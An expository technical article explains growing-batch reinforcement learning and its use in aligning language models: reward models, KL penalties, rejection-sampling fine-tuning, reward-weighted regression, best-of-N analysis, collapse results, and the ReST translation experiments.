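# Growing-batch reinforcement learning and its use for aligning language models with human preferences

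## What growing-batch reinforcement learning is

Growing-batch reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system in rounds. The system acts for a while under a fixed rule, and a dataset records what it did and how well that went. A training algorithm then works out a better rule using only that dataset. The system collects more data under the new rule, and the cycle repeats. Control engineers and roboticists developed the method. Developers of language models now use it to bring a model's answers closer to what people prefer. The model writes many answers, a second model scores them, and the first model trains on the best.

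Reinforcement learning in general is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of from correct examples. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates its vocabulary with a thermostat. The *state* is the room temperature. The *action* is to switch the heater on or off, and the *reward* is 1 whenever the temperature lies within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A *policy*, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives each action $a$ a probability in each state $s$. Because heating the room now changes the temperature later, the quantity to maximise is not the next reward but the *return*, the sum of rewards over a whole stretch of operation:

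$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of an immediate one. Learning means finding a policy with a high expected return.

### Where the data comes from

In online learning, the policy can change after every interaction. *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel, 2005) contrasts this with "batch mode", in which the learner must compute a policy in a single step from a set of records, each holding a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The records can be gathered in any way. Most researchers now call this offline reinforcement learning; "pure batch" is the older name.

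Growing-batch learning lies in between. The learner occasionally goes back to the environment with its latest policy and adds to the dataset, as Fu, Wu and Boulet, in *Batch Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, describe it; they note that most early work on batch methods used some version of this arrangement and not the pure one. The policy that generated the data is the *behaviour policy*. It stays fixed during collection, however bad it turns out to be. (A batch here is the whole stored dataset for a round of training, not the handful of examples that go into one gradient step.)

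The classic argument against relying on one large dataset collected in advance comes from a 2012 textbook chapter by Sascha Lange, Thomas Gabel and Martin Riedmiller. If the batch contains nothing from the regions that matter, such as the states close to the goal, no algorithm can learn a good policy from it. For example, a thermostat log from a mild July contains very little information about heating a house in January. Such gaps are hard to avoid because a random or uninformed policy rarely reaches the important regions, so collecting the right data already requires a rough idea of a good policy. Growing the batch addresses this problem gradually, as each policy reaches a little further than the last and provides data to train the next. Lange, Gabel and Riedmiller therefore call growing batch the usual choice for real systems.

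There are also practical reasons to update the policy in batches. Laroche and Tachet des Combes, in *Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a complete policy update takes too much computation to run at every time step, and that a system running on many devices with limited bandwidth cannot receive constant updates. But real projects, such as dialogue systems, crop management and drug treatment, almost never stop at one update. Offline methods tend to keep the new policy near the old one, which is sensible if no other update will follow. If another round follows, too much caution is a drawback, because the policy has to try new actions for the next batch to contain new information.

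Two techniques make learning from a stored batch work. *Experience replay* means keeping past interactions and training on them repeatedly, where a simple online learner would use each one for a single update and throw it away. *Fitting* means treating the whole batch as an ordinary supervised learning problem, so that one regression over all the data replaces a long string of small and possibly unstable corrections. The fitted Q iteration of Ernst and colleagues combines them. It estimates a function $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. The first regression predicts only the immediate reward. Each later one predicts

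$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}_{N-1}(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state in the record and $\hat{Q}_{N-1}$ is the previous estimate. Every pass over the same data therefore extends the planning horizon by one step.

The maximum in that formula also causes problems when the batch is fixed. It ranges over all actions, including ones the behaviour policy never tried, whose values the regression can only extrapolate. The maximum favours estimates that are too high, and their errors spread to other states. Fu and colleagues report that standard deep reinforcement learning methods often perform poorly on fixed data for this reason. In a growing batch, the next round of data includes the overrated action and its actual outcome.

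### Later names for the same setting

The setting has since had several names. Laroche and Tachet des Combes treat "multi-batch" and "growing batch" as synonyms. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (2020) introduced "deployment efficiency", which measures how many times the data-collecting policy changes during learning, rather than the total amount of data. Ten policies that collect 100,000 interactions each use as much data as a million policies that collect one each, but only the first plan is feasible in a hospital. Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for simulated robots, uses half a million to a million policies on standard benchmarks.

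Theorists call this setting limited or low adaptivity, and study how few batches a learner needs. In bandit problems, where each decision stands alone, it needs very few. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a number of batches proportional to $\log\log T$ is enough to learn about as fast as a fully online method over $T$ interactions, and $\log\log T$ is under 3 for a million interactions. Problems with many dependent steps are harder. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that without extra assumptions no constant number of deployments is enough, and traces part of the difficulty to long horizons. Two batches easily solve some of the known worst cases for one, but *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that adding a second batch does not, in general,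 fix most of the problems of offline learning. When the learner describes its problem with $d$ features and a linear model, the number of batches it needs grows at least as fast as $\log\log d$.

### Text generation as a decision problem

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) and many other works therefore describe alignment training as a decision process, using the terms above. The model is the policy. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The action is the next token, and adding it to the text gives the next state. The model usually receives a single reward, after the last token, for the whole answer.

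With nothing to collect along the way, one can fold all the token choices into a single choice among complete answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the policy gives the answer the probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

and the task is to shift probability towards answers with high reward. Lambert describes this one-step reading as the standard one: prompts come from a dataset, an answer does not determine the next prompt, and there is no discounting. It stops being accurate for long conversations and for agents that use tools, where an early answer does shape what comes next.

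Some of the classical problems with growing-batch reinforcement learning are milder for language models. Training starts from a model that already writes passable answers, so even the first round begins with a roughly good policy. Treating each answer as a single step also removes the difficulty of long horizons. Coverage is still a problem, because even a short prompt has an astronomical number of possible answers, a batch holds perhaps a few dozen of them, and training can only promote answers that the batch contains.

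### Scores from human comparisons

A thermostat can read its reward off a thermometer. Nothing comparable exists for "a helpful answer", so developers train a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. The raw material is human comparisons. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, which need not be a good one; both may be wrong. The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

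$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, people should choose each one half the time. If the scores differ by 1, people should choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. To build the network, developers typically take a language model and add a small output layer that produces a single score. They then train the network to minimise $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$, averaged over all comparisons, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Lambert notes that developers most often make only one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting.

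The loss depends only on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change the loss. Filtering a batch with a single cut-off for all prompts therefore relies on comparisons between prompts, which the training loss does not constrain.

A second quantity measures how far training has moved the policy. The Kullback-Leibler or *KL divergence* between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

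$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is the average, over answers drawn from $P$, of how much more likely $P$ makes them than $Q$ does, on a logarithmic scale. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical. Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5 and, after training, gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.37 nats. Taken the other way round it is 0.51, so the order matters. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the general name for training against a reward model of this kind, commonly maximises the expected score minus a multiple of the divergence from the starting model:

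$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

A larger penalty coefficient $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that drifts far enough from the reference model will produce badly written answers that still receive high rewards.

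### The loop

With a policy and a reward model in hand, one *round* of growing-batch training runs as follows.

1. **Generate.** Take a set of prompts and sample several answers to each from the current policy.
2. **Score.** Run every prompt and answer through the reward model.
3. **Select.** Keep the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, or the highest-scoring answers overall.
4. **Train.** Update the policy on the selected answers, without sampling any new ones.
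5. **Repeat.** Use the updated policy to generate the next batch.

The procedure is usually called *rejection-sampling fine-tuning* when the training in step 4 is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which is also used to teach a model to imitate human-written answers. Lambert calls it "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in the field. The name comes from statistics, where rejection sampling means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample from and discarding the draws that fail a test. Steps 1 to 3 without the training are *best-of-N* sampling, which gives the user a better answer without changing the model. The term *expert iteration* comes from game-playing programs, in which a search procedure finds better moves than the policy would choose unaided and the policy learns to imitate them. For language models, sampling many answers and filtering them replaces the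 search.

*Iterative DPO* changes the selection and the training. Each round keeps a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the first relative to the second. Much the same cycle also goes by other names. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) explicitly based their method on growing-batch reinforcement learning. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplifies their method to one generating step and one training step per round, and *ReST meets ReAct* applies a similar loop to an agent that looks up information before it answers. The title of *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses the word "online", which in this literature can mean simply that new data arrives between rounds.

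People also use "on-policy" inconsistently. Strictly, data is on-policy when the current version of the policy generated it, and off-policy otherwise. Lambert observes that researchers working on preference training extend the term to answers from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. The strict meaning is the useful one in a growing-batch loop. The batch is on-policy for the first gradient step of a round and slightly off-policy from the second onward, because the policy has changed since it generated the data.

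The word "growing" can also mislead, because many language-model versions train only on the newest batch and discard the rest. In the classical method, as Laroche and Tachet des Combes define it, the dataset grows because each new policy is trained on all past batches, along with a record of which policy generated each one.

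## Why training on selected samples improves a model

Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a prompt. It writes A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The mean reward is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. The model can already write C, the highest-scoring answer, but rarely does. A round of selection and training moves probability away from A and towards C.

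We can calculate how much training on selected samples improves a model if we assume that the batch is so large that sampling noise disappears and that the model fits the selected answers exactly. Fine-tuning maximises the average log-probability of the training answers. If those answers follow a distribution $q$, that average is $\sum_y q(y)\log \pi(y)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the model's probability of producing answer $y$. The average is largest when $\pi = q$, so the fine-tuned model has the same distribution as the selected answers, and we can calculate the improvement from that distribution.

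### Keeping the answers above a threshold

Take a threshold $\tau$ and let $a$ be the acceptance rate, the probability that a sampled answer scores above $\tau$. After an exact fit, the new policy is the old one conditioned on passing:

$$\pi'(y) = \begin{cases} \pi(y)/a & \text{if } r(y) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The old mean reward is a weighted average over the two groups of answers:

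$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = a\,\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{pass}] + (1-a)\,\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{fail}]$$

Every passing answer scores higher than every failing one, so when some answers pass and others fail, the mean reward of the passing group exceeds the overall mean. The new policy's mean reward equals that of the passing group, so it is higher than the old policy's. Gulcehre and colleagues set their first threshold above the policy's current mean score, which guarantees improvement, but any threshold that some answers pass and others fail also guarantees it.

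In the example, setting the threshold at the mean reward of 0.36 removes A and leaves B and C. Their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the mean reward rises to 0.60.

The distance moved is just as easy to calculate. Each surviving answer has become exactly $1/a$ times as likely, so the logarithm inside the KL divergence is the same for all of them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) = \ln\frac{1}{a}$$

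With $a = 0.4$, the divergence $\ln(1/a)$ from the old policy is 0.92 nats. It is 0.69 nats if half the answers are kept and 4.6 if one in a hundred is. This is the smallest divergence possible for a policy whose answers all pass, because any other such policy diverges from the old one by $\ln(1/a)$ plus its own divergence from $\pi'$. Logging a filter's acceptance rate therefore gives an estimate, before any training, of how far the round will pull the policy.

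### Using the rewards as weights

A filter treats a barely passing answer and an excellent one alike. In the example B and C keep their old ratio of three to one, although C is much better. The alternative is to keep every answer and weight its term in the training loss by its reward, which must not be negative. The exact fit is then

$$\pi'(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,r(y)}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}$$

and its mean reward is

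$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^2]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]} = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_\pi[r]}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}$$

The second form follows because $\mathbb{E}[r^2]$ is the variance plus the square of the mean. Variance is never negative, so the mean reward never falls, and it stays the same only when all the policy's answers have the same reward. Here the variance is 0.0504, so the gain is 0.0504/0.36 = 0.14 and the mean rises from 0.36 to 0.50. A second round with fresh samples raises the mean to 0.64.

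| | Start | Filter at the mean | One weighted round | Two weighted rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reward 0.2) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| B (reward 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| C (reward 0.9) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Mean reward | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| KL divergence from start (nats) | 0 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.61 |

Two weighted rounds reach a higher mean than the single filter and end up closer to the starting policy, but they need two batches instead of one.

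The gain depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 1 to all three rewards leaves their ranking and the variance of 0.0504 unchanged but raises the mean to 1.36, so the improvement shrinks from 0.14 to 0.04. This is a problem for reward models trained on comparisons, whose scores have an arbitrary offset and are often negative. A common solution is to weight samples by $e^{r/\beta}$, which is always positive and gives the same policy after any shift. The fitted policy is then proportional to $\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which is also the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective of RLHF with the sampling policy as the reference model.

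Weighting whole answers also adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens, so nobody has to assign credit to tokens separately. In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) derive the same update for problems with many steps. It multiplies the probability of each action by $Q(s,a)/V(s)$, the expected return after that action divided by the expected return before it. In a language model, a token therefore becomes more likely if answers that continue from it score better than average. They prove that the expected return rises at every state where the available actions differ in value, and that repeated updates converge to the best possible policy. The convergence proof assumes a policy that can represent any distribution exactly, which no neural network can do.

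### The expectation-maximisation argument

Dayan and Hinton (1997) showed in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* that this type of weighted update is guaranteed to increase the mean return even when it makes large changes to the parameters. Ordinary gradient methods lack this guarantee because a gradient only describes the effect of small steps. *Reinforcement learning by reward-weighted regression for operational space control* (2007) extended the idea to robots, which cannot feasibly try out random policies, and named the method *reward-weighted regression*.

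Rewards can be read as probabilities of success. If a rater approves of A 20% of the time, B 50% and C 90%, the mean reward is the overall probability of approval, and the weighted update is Bayes' rule. The probability that the answer was C, given that the rater approved, is 0.09/0.36 = 0.25, as in the table.

Expectation-maximisation is a standard method for fitting models with an unobserved quantity, and the unobserved quantity here is which answer would lead to approval. *Beyond Human Data* gives the derivation for language models. For any distribution $q$ over answers,

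$$\log \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] = \log \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)\,r(y)}{q(y)} \;\ge\; \sum_y q(y)\log r(y) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The algorithm increases the right-hand side, which we call $L(\pi, q)$, by alternating between two steps.

1. **E-step.** Hold the policy fixed and choose the best $q$. The solution is $q(y) \propto \pi(y)\,r(y)$, and with this choice the two sides are equal. In the loop, this step is sampling and scoring.
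2. **M-step.** Hold $q$ fixed and choose a policy $\pi'$ that brings $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi')$ down. In the loop, this step is fine-tuning on the weighted samples.

Chaining the steps gives

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r] \;\ge\; L(\pi', q) \;\ge\; L(\pi, q) = \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]$$

The middle inequality holds as long as the new policy fits $q$ better than the old one did, even if the fit is not exact. This makes the argument much more useful than the arithmetic above.

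The derivation still works if any non-negative, non-decreasing function of the reward replaces $r$. A threshold filter is one such function, equal to 1 above $\tau$ and 0 below it, so *Beyond Human Data* can describe the successive training steps of Gulcehre and colleagues, with their rising thresholds, as M-steps that each use a different function. But the guarantee depends on the function, and with a filter it is only that the acceptance rate cannot fall. Mean reward could in principle go down, because after an imperfect fit more answers may pass while the ones that fail get worse.

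### How it relates to the policy gradient

Online reinforcement learning usually follows the *policy gradient*, the direction in parameter space that raises mean reward fastest:

$$\nabla \,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\,\big]$$

The gradient of reward-weighted fine-tuning has the same form as the online policy gradient, except that the answers come from the behaviour policy instead of the policy being trained. These two policies are the same at the first step of a round, so the gradients are too. Gulcehre and colleagues note that, early in training, their filtering update resembles an online policy gradient in which a pass or fail replaces the value of the answer.

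The agreement does not last. Give the three-answer model one adjustable number (a logit) for each answer. At the start, both methods push the logits of A, B and C by −0.096, +0.042 and +0.054. Once the model has fitted the weighted batch, at probabilities 0.33, 0.42 and 0.25, the fine-tuning gradient is zero. The policy gradient at that same point is −0.10, 0 and +0.10. Moving more probability from A to C would still raise the mean reward, but the old batch provides no push in that direction. (Multiplying each term by an importance weight would restore the true gradient, at the price of noisier estimates.)

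Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a bound. For any positive number $z$, $z \ge 1 + \ln z$. Applying this to the ratio of the new to the old probability of each answer gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)\ln\frac{\pi'(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

The last term is the improvement in the reward-weighted log-likelihood, which fine-tuning maximises. Fine-tuning on filtered answers is the special case in which every reward is 0 or 1. Supervised training on selected samples therefore maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective, but the bound gets looser as the policy moves away from the one that generated the samples. In the example, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.06 from one weighted round, while the actual gain is 0.14. Qin and Springenberg tighten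 the bound by reweighting the samples during training. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* finds that another recent method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, is equivalent to a particular choice of such weights.

Training on positive examples alone is stable because it favors policies near the distribution that produced the data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that this also limits how much the policy can improve before the next round of sampling. Fresh samples from the new policy make the two gradients match again.

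### What repetition adds

Whether a second round of training helps depends on which of the improved policy's answers the selection rule keeps. If the first round fits the distribution of selected answers exactly, every new answer passes the same threshold, so filtering again at that threshold doesn't change the policy. In practice, loops with a fixed pass-or-fail test, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct, do gain from a few more rounds, but only because the first fit was incomplete.

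A relative rule, such as keeping the top 10% of each batch, continues to improve the policy over successive rounds because the cut-off rises as the policy gets better. Three rounds of filtering and training leave the top 0.1% of the original distribution, the same policy as a single filter that keeps one answer in a thousand. The single filter takes about 1,000 draws for each answer it keeps. The three rounds take about 10 draws each per kept answer, or 30 in all, because the later rounds sample from a policy that already avoids most of the bad answers. Both methods move the policy the same distance, $3 \ln 10 = \ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats.

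Repeated rounds of training on best-of-N answers can match a single round with a larger $N$. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random answer from the policy scores no higher than $y$. The best of $N$ independent answers scores no higher than $y$ only if all $N$ do, which has probability $F(y)^N$. If the model learns this distribution exactly and the procedure runs again, the probability becomes $(F(y)^N)^N = F(y)^{N^2}$. Best-of-N repeated $k$ times therefore equals best-of-$N^k$, so three rounds of best-of-4 match one round of best-of-64 with 12 draws per kept answer instead of 64. *BOND* (2024), which trains a model to imitate its own best-of-N answers, relies on this. It uses the smallest useful value, $N = 2$, and updates the sampling policy repeatedly during training, which also makes training more stable.

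All these savings assume that each intermediate fit is exact. Errors in an early round carry over into the policy that generates the next batch. A single large selection from the original model avoids this problem because there are no earlier rounds.

### How far best-of-N moves the policy

Papers that plot reward against KL divergence usually take the divergence of best-of-N from a formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(N)} \,\|\, \pi) \approx \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

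The KL divergence of best-of-$N$ sampling from the original policy can be calculated by ranking answers by their quantile $u$, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under the original policy, $u$ is uniform. The best of $N$ answers has density $N u^{N-1}$, and the KL divergence is the average of $\ln(N u^{N-1})$ under that density, which equals $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. This is 0.64 nats for $N = 4$ and 3.17 nats for $N = 64$. A filter that keeps the top $1/N$ of answers uses the same number of draws per kept answer but gives a KL divergence of $\ln N$, which is almost one nat more when $N$ is large.

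The derivation treats quantiles as continuous, which amounts to assuming that the same answer never appears twice among the $N$ samples. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. As $N$ increases, the formula grows without limit, but the policy can never be more than $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats from the original model, the distance it reaches if it always gives the good answer. The bound is close to exact when $N^2$ times the probability of the most likely answer is much smaller than 1. This is often true of paragraph-length answers sampled with some randomness, but not of one-word answers or nearly deterministic models. The three-answer model is far from meeting this condition, and its best-of-4 policy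 (probabilities of 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34, mean reward 0.60) is 0.52 nats from the original model, compared with 0.64 from the formula.

Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of $N$ answers beats a single answer from the original policy at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time, or 80% for best-of-4. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the divergence in the opposite direction, from the original policy to the new one, by $N - 1 - \ln N$. This bound grows much faster, to about 59 nats at $N = 64$, because the divergence in this direction is large when answers that were common become very rare.

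The divergences from successive rounds of best-of-N do not add up to the total divergence from the original model, although they do for threshold filters. In three rounds of best-of-4, each policy diverges from the previous one by at most 0.64 nats, which sums to 1.9, but the final policy is best-of-64 and can diverge from the original model by 3.17 nats. Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one therefore underestimates drift, which should be measured against the original model.

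### Where the loop ends up

If selection keeps raising the mean as long as rewards vary, the only place to stop is where they no longer vary. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove this for a loop modelled on image generators such as Midjourney, which offer a user four pictures to choose from. In their model a generator produces $K$ candidates, a person picks candidate $k$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x_k)}$, and the next generator trains only on the picks. Each round raises the average of $e^{r}$ by at least

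$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[e^{r}\big]}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward the first generator can reach. Repeated forever, the loop converges to the first generator's distribution restricted to outputs with reward $r_*$. Everything else disappears, including outputs that are only slightly worse.

The theorem implies a limit on the gains as well as on diversity. Selection only redistributes probability among answers the first model could already give, so it ends with the best of those answers and cannot produce a better one. A real network may improve somewhat more, because what it learns from one prompt carries over to others, but the theorem does not cover this effect.

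Ferbach and colleagues also find an exact link to RLHF. When $K$ is very large, one round multiplies each output's probability by $e^{r}$ and rescales, so $t$ rounds multiply it by $e^{tr}$. The resulting distribution is the solution of RLHF's KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 1/t$. Running more rounds is therefore equivalent to weakening the penalty, so the number of rounds controls regularisation even in a loop with no explicit penalty. Small values of $K$ also regularise, because one round can make an output at most $K$ times as likely.

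Mixing in data from a fixed reference distribution, such as human-written answers or samples from the original model, stops the collapse. Ferbach and colleagues show that if the share of selected samples in the training data is below $1/K$, the policy stays within a fixed divergence of the reference however long the loop runs. With four candidates and a fifth of the data selected, the divergence is at most 1.39 nats. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) derives the same cut-off by a different method. Below it, the loop converges to a single endpoint, and small errors in the reward shift the trajectory only slightly. Without reference data, the loop still converges, but small errors can change the outcome completely. For example, if two equally likely answers have true rewards of 0.90 and 0.89,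 the loop ends up giving only the first, but an error of 0.02 in the reward model would make it give only the second.

These results apply to infinitely many rounds. With weights of $e^r$, five rounds would make the first of those two answers only 5% more likely than the second. A loop that stops after a few rounds can lose a lot of diversity when rewards differ widely, but it will not collapse onto one of two answers with nearly equal rewards. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* shows that selecting with several different reward functions can also mitigate the collapse, without reference data.

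### Where the guarantee fails

**Imperfect fitting.** A network shares its parameters across all prompts, so a better fit on some can mean a worse fit on others. The bounds above then hold only for the average over prompts, not for each prompt. Štrupl and colleagues point out that reward-weighted regression gives fitting errors more weight in states that the policy visits often and that already have a high value. For a language model, the prompts with the lowest rewards therefore have the least influence on training.

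The derivations use the policy's true distribution, but the loop has only a batch of samples from it. With four samples per prompt, C is missing from the batch 66% of the time. Fitting such a batch exactly would give C zero probability, and no later round could recover it. In 13% of batches all four samples are A, and weighted training on one of those would lower the mean reward from 0.36 to 0.20. Networks do not fit a handful of samples this exactly unless they are trained on them for too long, which is one reason to stop early.

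A single score threshold can fail to select the better answers when prompts differ in difficulty. Suppose answers to an easy prompt score between 0.7 and 0.9 and answers to a hard one between 0.1 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 accepts every answer to the easy prompt and none to the hard one. The overall acceptance rate of 50% looks healthy, but the threshold hasn't separated better answers from worse ones on either prompt. Gulcehre and colleagues warn that a single threshold can leave the harder prompts with no training data, and they also test thresholds set separately for each prompt. Reward models trained on comparisons make the problem worse because their scores have an arbitrary offset that can differ from prompt to prompt.

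**Noisy scores.** If the same answer can receive different scores, a filter may accept answers that scored well by luck. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. The first always scores 0.6, and the second scores 1.0 30% of the time and 0 otherwise, so the mean reward is 0.45. A threshold of 0.8 accepts the second answer when it scores 1.0 and never accepts the first, so training on the accepted samples lowers the mean to 0.30. Gulcehre and colleagues acknowledge this risk in environments with random outcomes and avoid it by treating translation as deterministic. The risk is present when the score depends on a single human rating or on what a search engine happened to return to an agent.

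Weighting by the raw reward is safe here because the noise averages out. The two answers get average weights of 0.6 and 0.3, and the mean rises to 0.50. Exponential weights are less safe. In the analysis by Zhao and colleagues, where raters disagree and individual raters are inconsistent, the loop favours the answers with the highest average $e^{\text{score}}$, which may not have the highest average score. For example, an answer that half of the raters score +2 and the other half −2 has an average weight of 3.8, while one that everybody scores 0 has a weight of 1. The loop therefore favours the answer that raters disagree about, even though both have an average score of zero.

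## A complete run: Reinforced Self-Training on translation

In August 2023, Gulcehre and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested their growing-batch method, Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), on machine translation. Each prompt is a sentence, and each answer is a translation of it. Translation suited the test because good automatic scoring models already existed, so the team didn't have to build a reward model. The translation models are tiny by current standards, but the paper documents the loop from start to finish and compares the reward scores with human ratings. The version of the method with the highest reward scores was not the one that people rated highest.

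### The algorithm

Each round of ReST has a *Grow step*, which generates and scores a batch, and one or more *Improve steps*, which train the model on that batch.

1. Train a model on a dataset of human translations in the ordinary supervised way.
2. Grow: sample several translations of every source sentence from the current model, and add the original human translations to the batch.
3. Score everything in the batch with the reward model and store the scores.
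4. Improve: set a threshold above the batch's mean reward, which guarantees improvement if the fit is exact. Fine-tune the model on the translations that pass, until its reward on held-out sentences stops rising.
5. Raise the threshold, filter the same batch again, and continue training from the model that step 4 produced, at a lower learning rate. Repeat for the chosen number of Improve steps.
6. Return to step 2 with the latest model, for the chosen number of Grow steps.

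Each Improve step minimises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_g}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[r(x,y) > \tau]\;\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)\,\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the batch, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a translation that scores above the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ can be any loss that works on stored data. With $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the usual likelihood loss, an Improve step is just supervised fine-tuning on the translations that pass.

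Sampling takes a lot of compute, so Reinforced Self-Training reuses the samples from each Grow step for several Improve steps. Each higher threshold leaves fewer but better examples. Language models overfit small datasets quickly, so each Improve step continues from the previous model with a lower learning rate.

If every fit were exact, the intermediate thresholds would make no difference, because all the Improve steps in a round filter the same batch. Training at 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.9 would give the same policy as training once at 0.9. The gradual schedule can help only because real fits are inexact. A model that has already improved on a large, mediocre subset has less to learn from a small, excellent one. *Beyond Human Data* later dropped the schedule in its simplified variant, ReST-EM.

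The human translations stay in the batch to keep the policy from drifting too far, but they must pass the same filter as the model's samples. With 100 samples and one human translation per source sentence, the human translations also make up only about 1% of the batch before filtering, assuming that training draws on both sources in proportion to their size.

### Data, models and reward

Gulcehre and colleagues used two public datasets and one internal one, each with a different language pair.

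| | IWSLT 2014 | WMT 2020 | Web Domain (internal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | German to English | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
| Candidates per source sentence | 100 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Batch size per Grow step | 16 million | 890 million | 3 million |
| Improve steps | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Sentences for evaluation | 7,466 | 2,000 | 6,000 |

The models were small Transformers with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and those for the two public datasets had tens of millions of parameters. For the internal data, the loop started from a model already trained on a much larger corpus and ran only on a fine-tuning set of about 3,000 source sentences.

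They sampled at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature rescales the model's token probabilities, and a value below 1 favours the tokens that were already likely. At 0.8 the candidates still covered a wide range of rewards. The thresholds, on a reward scale from 0 to 1, were 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Runs with fewer Improve steps skipped the lower values, so the four steps on Chinese-English began at a threshold of 0.8. Each Improve step ran for 500,000 gradient steps, and they then kept the checkpoint with the highest reward score.

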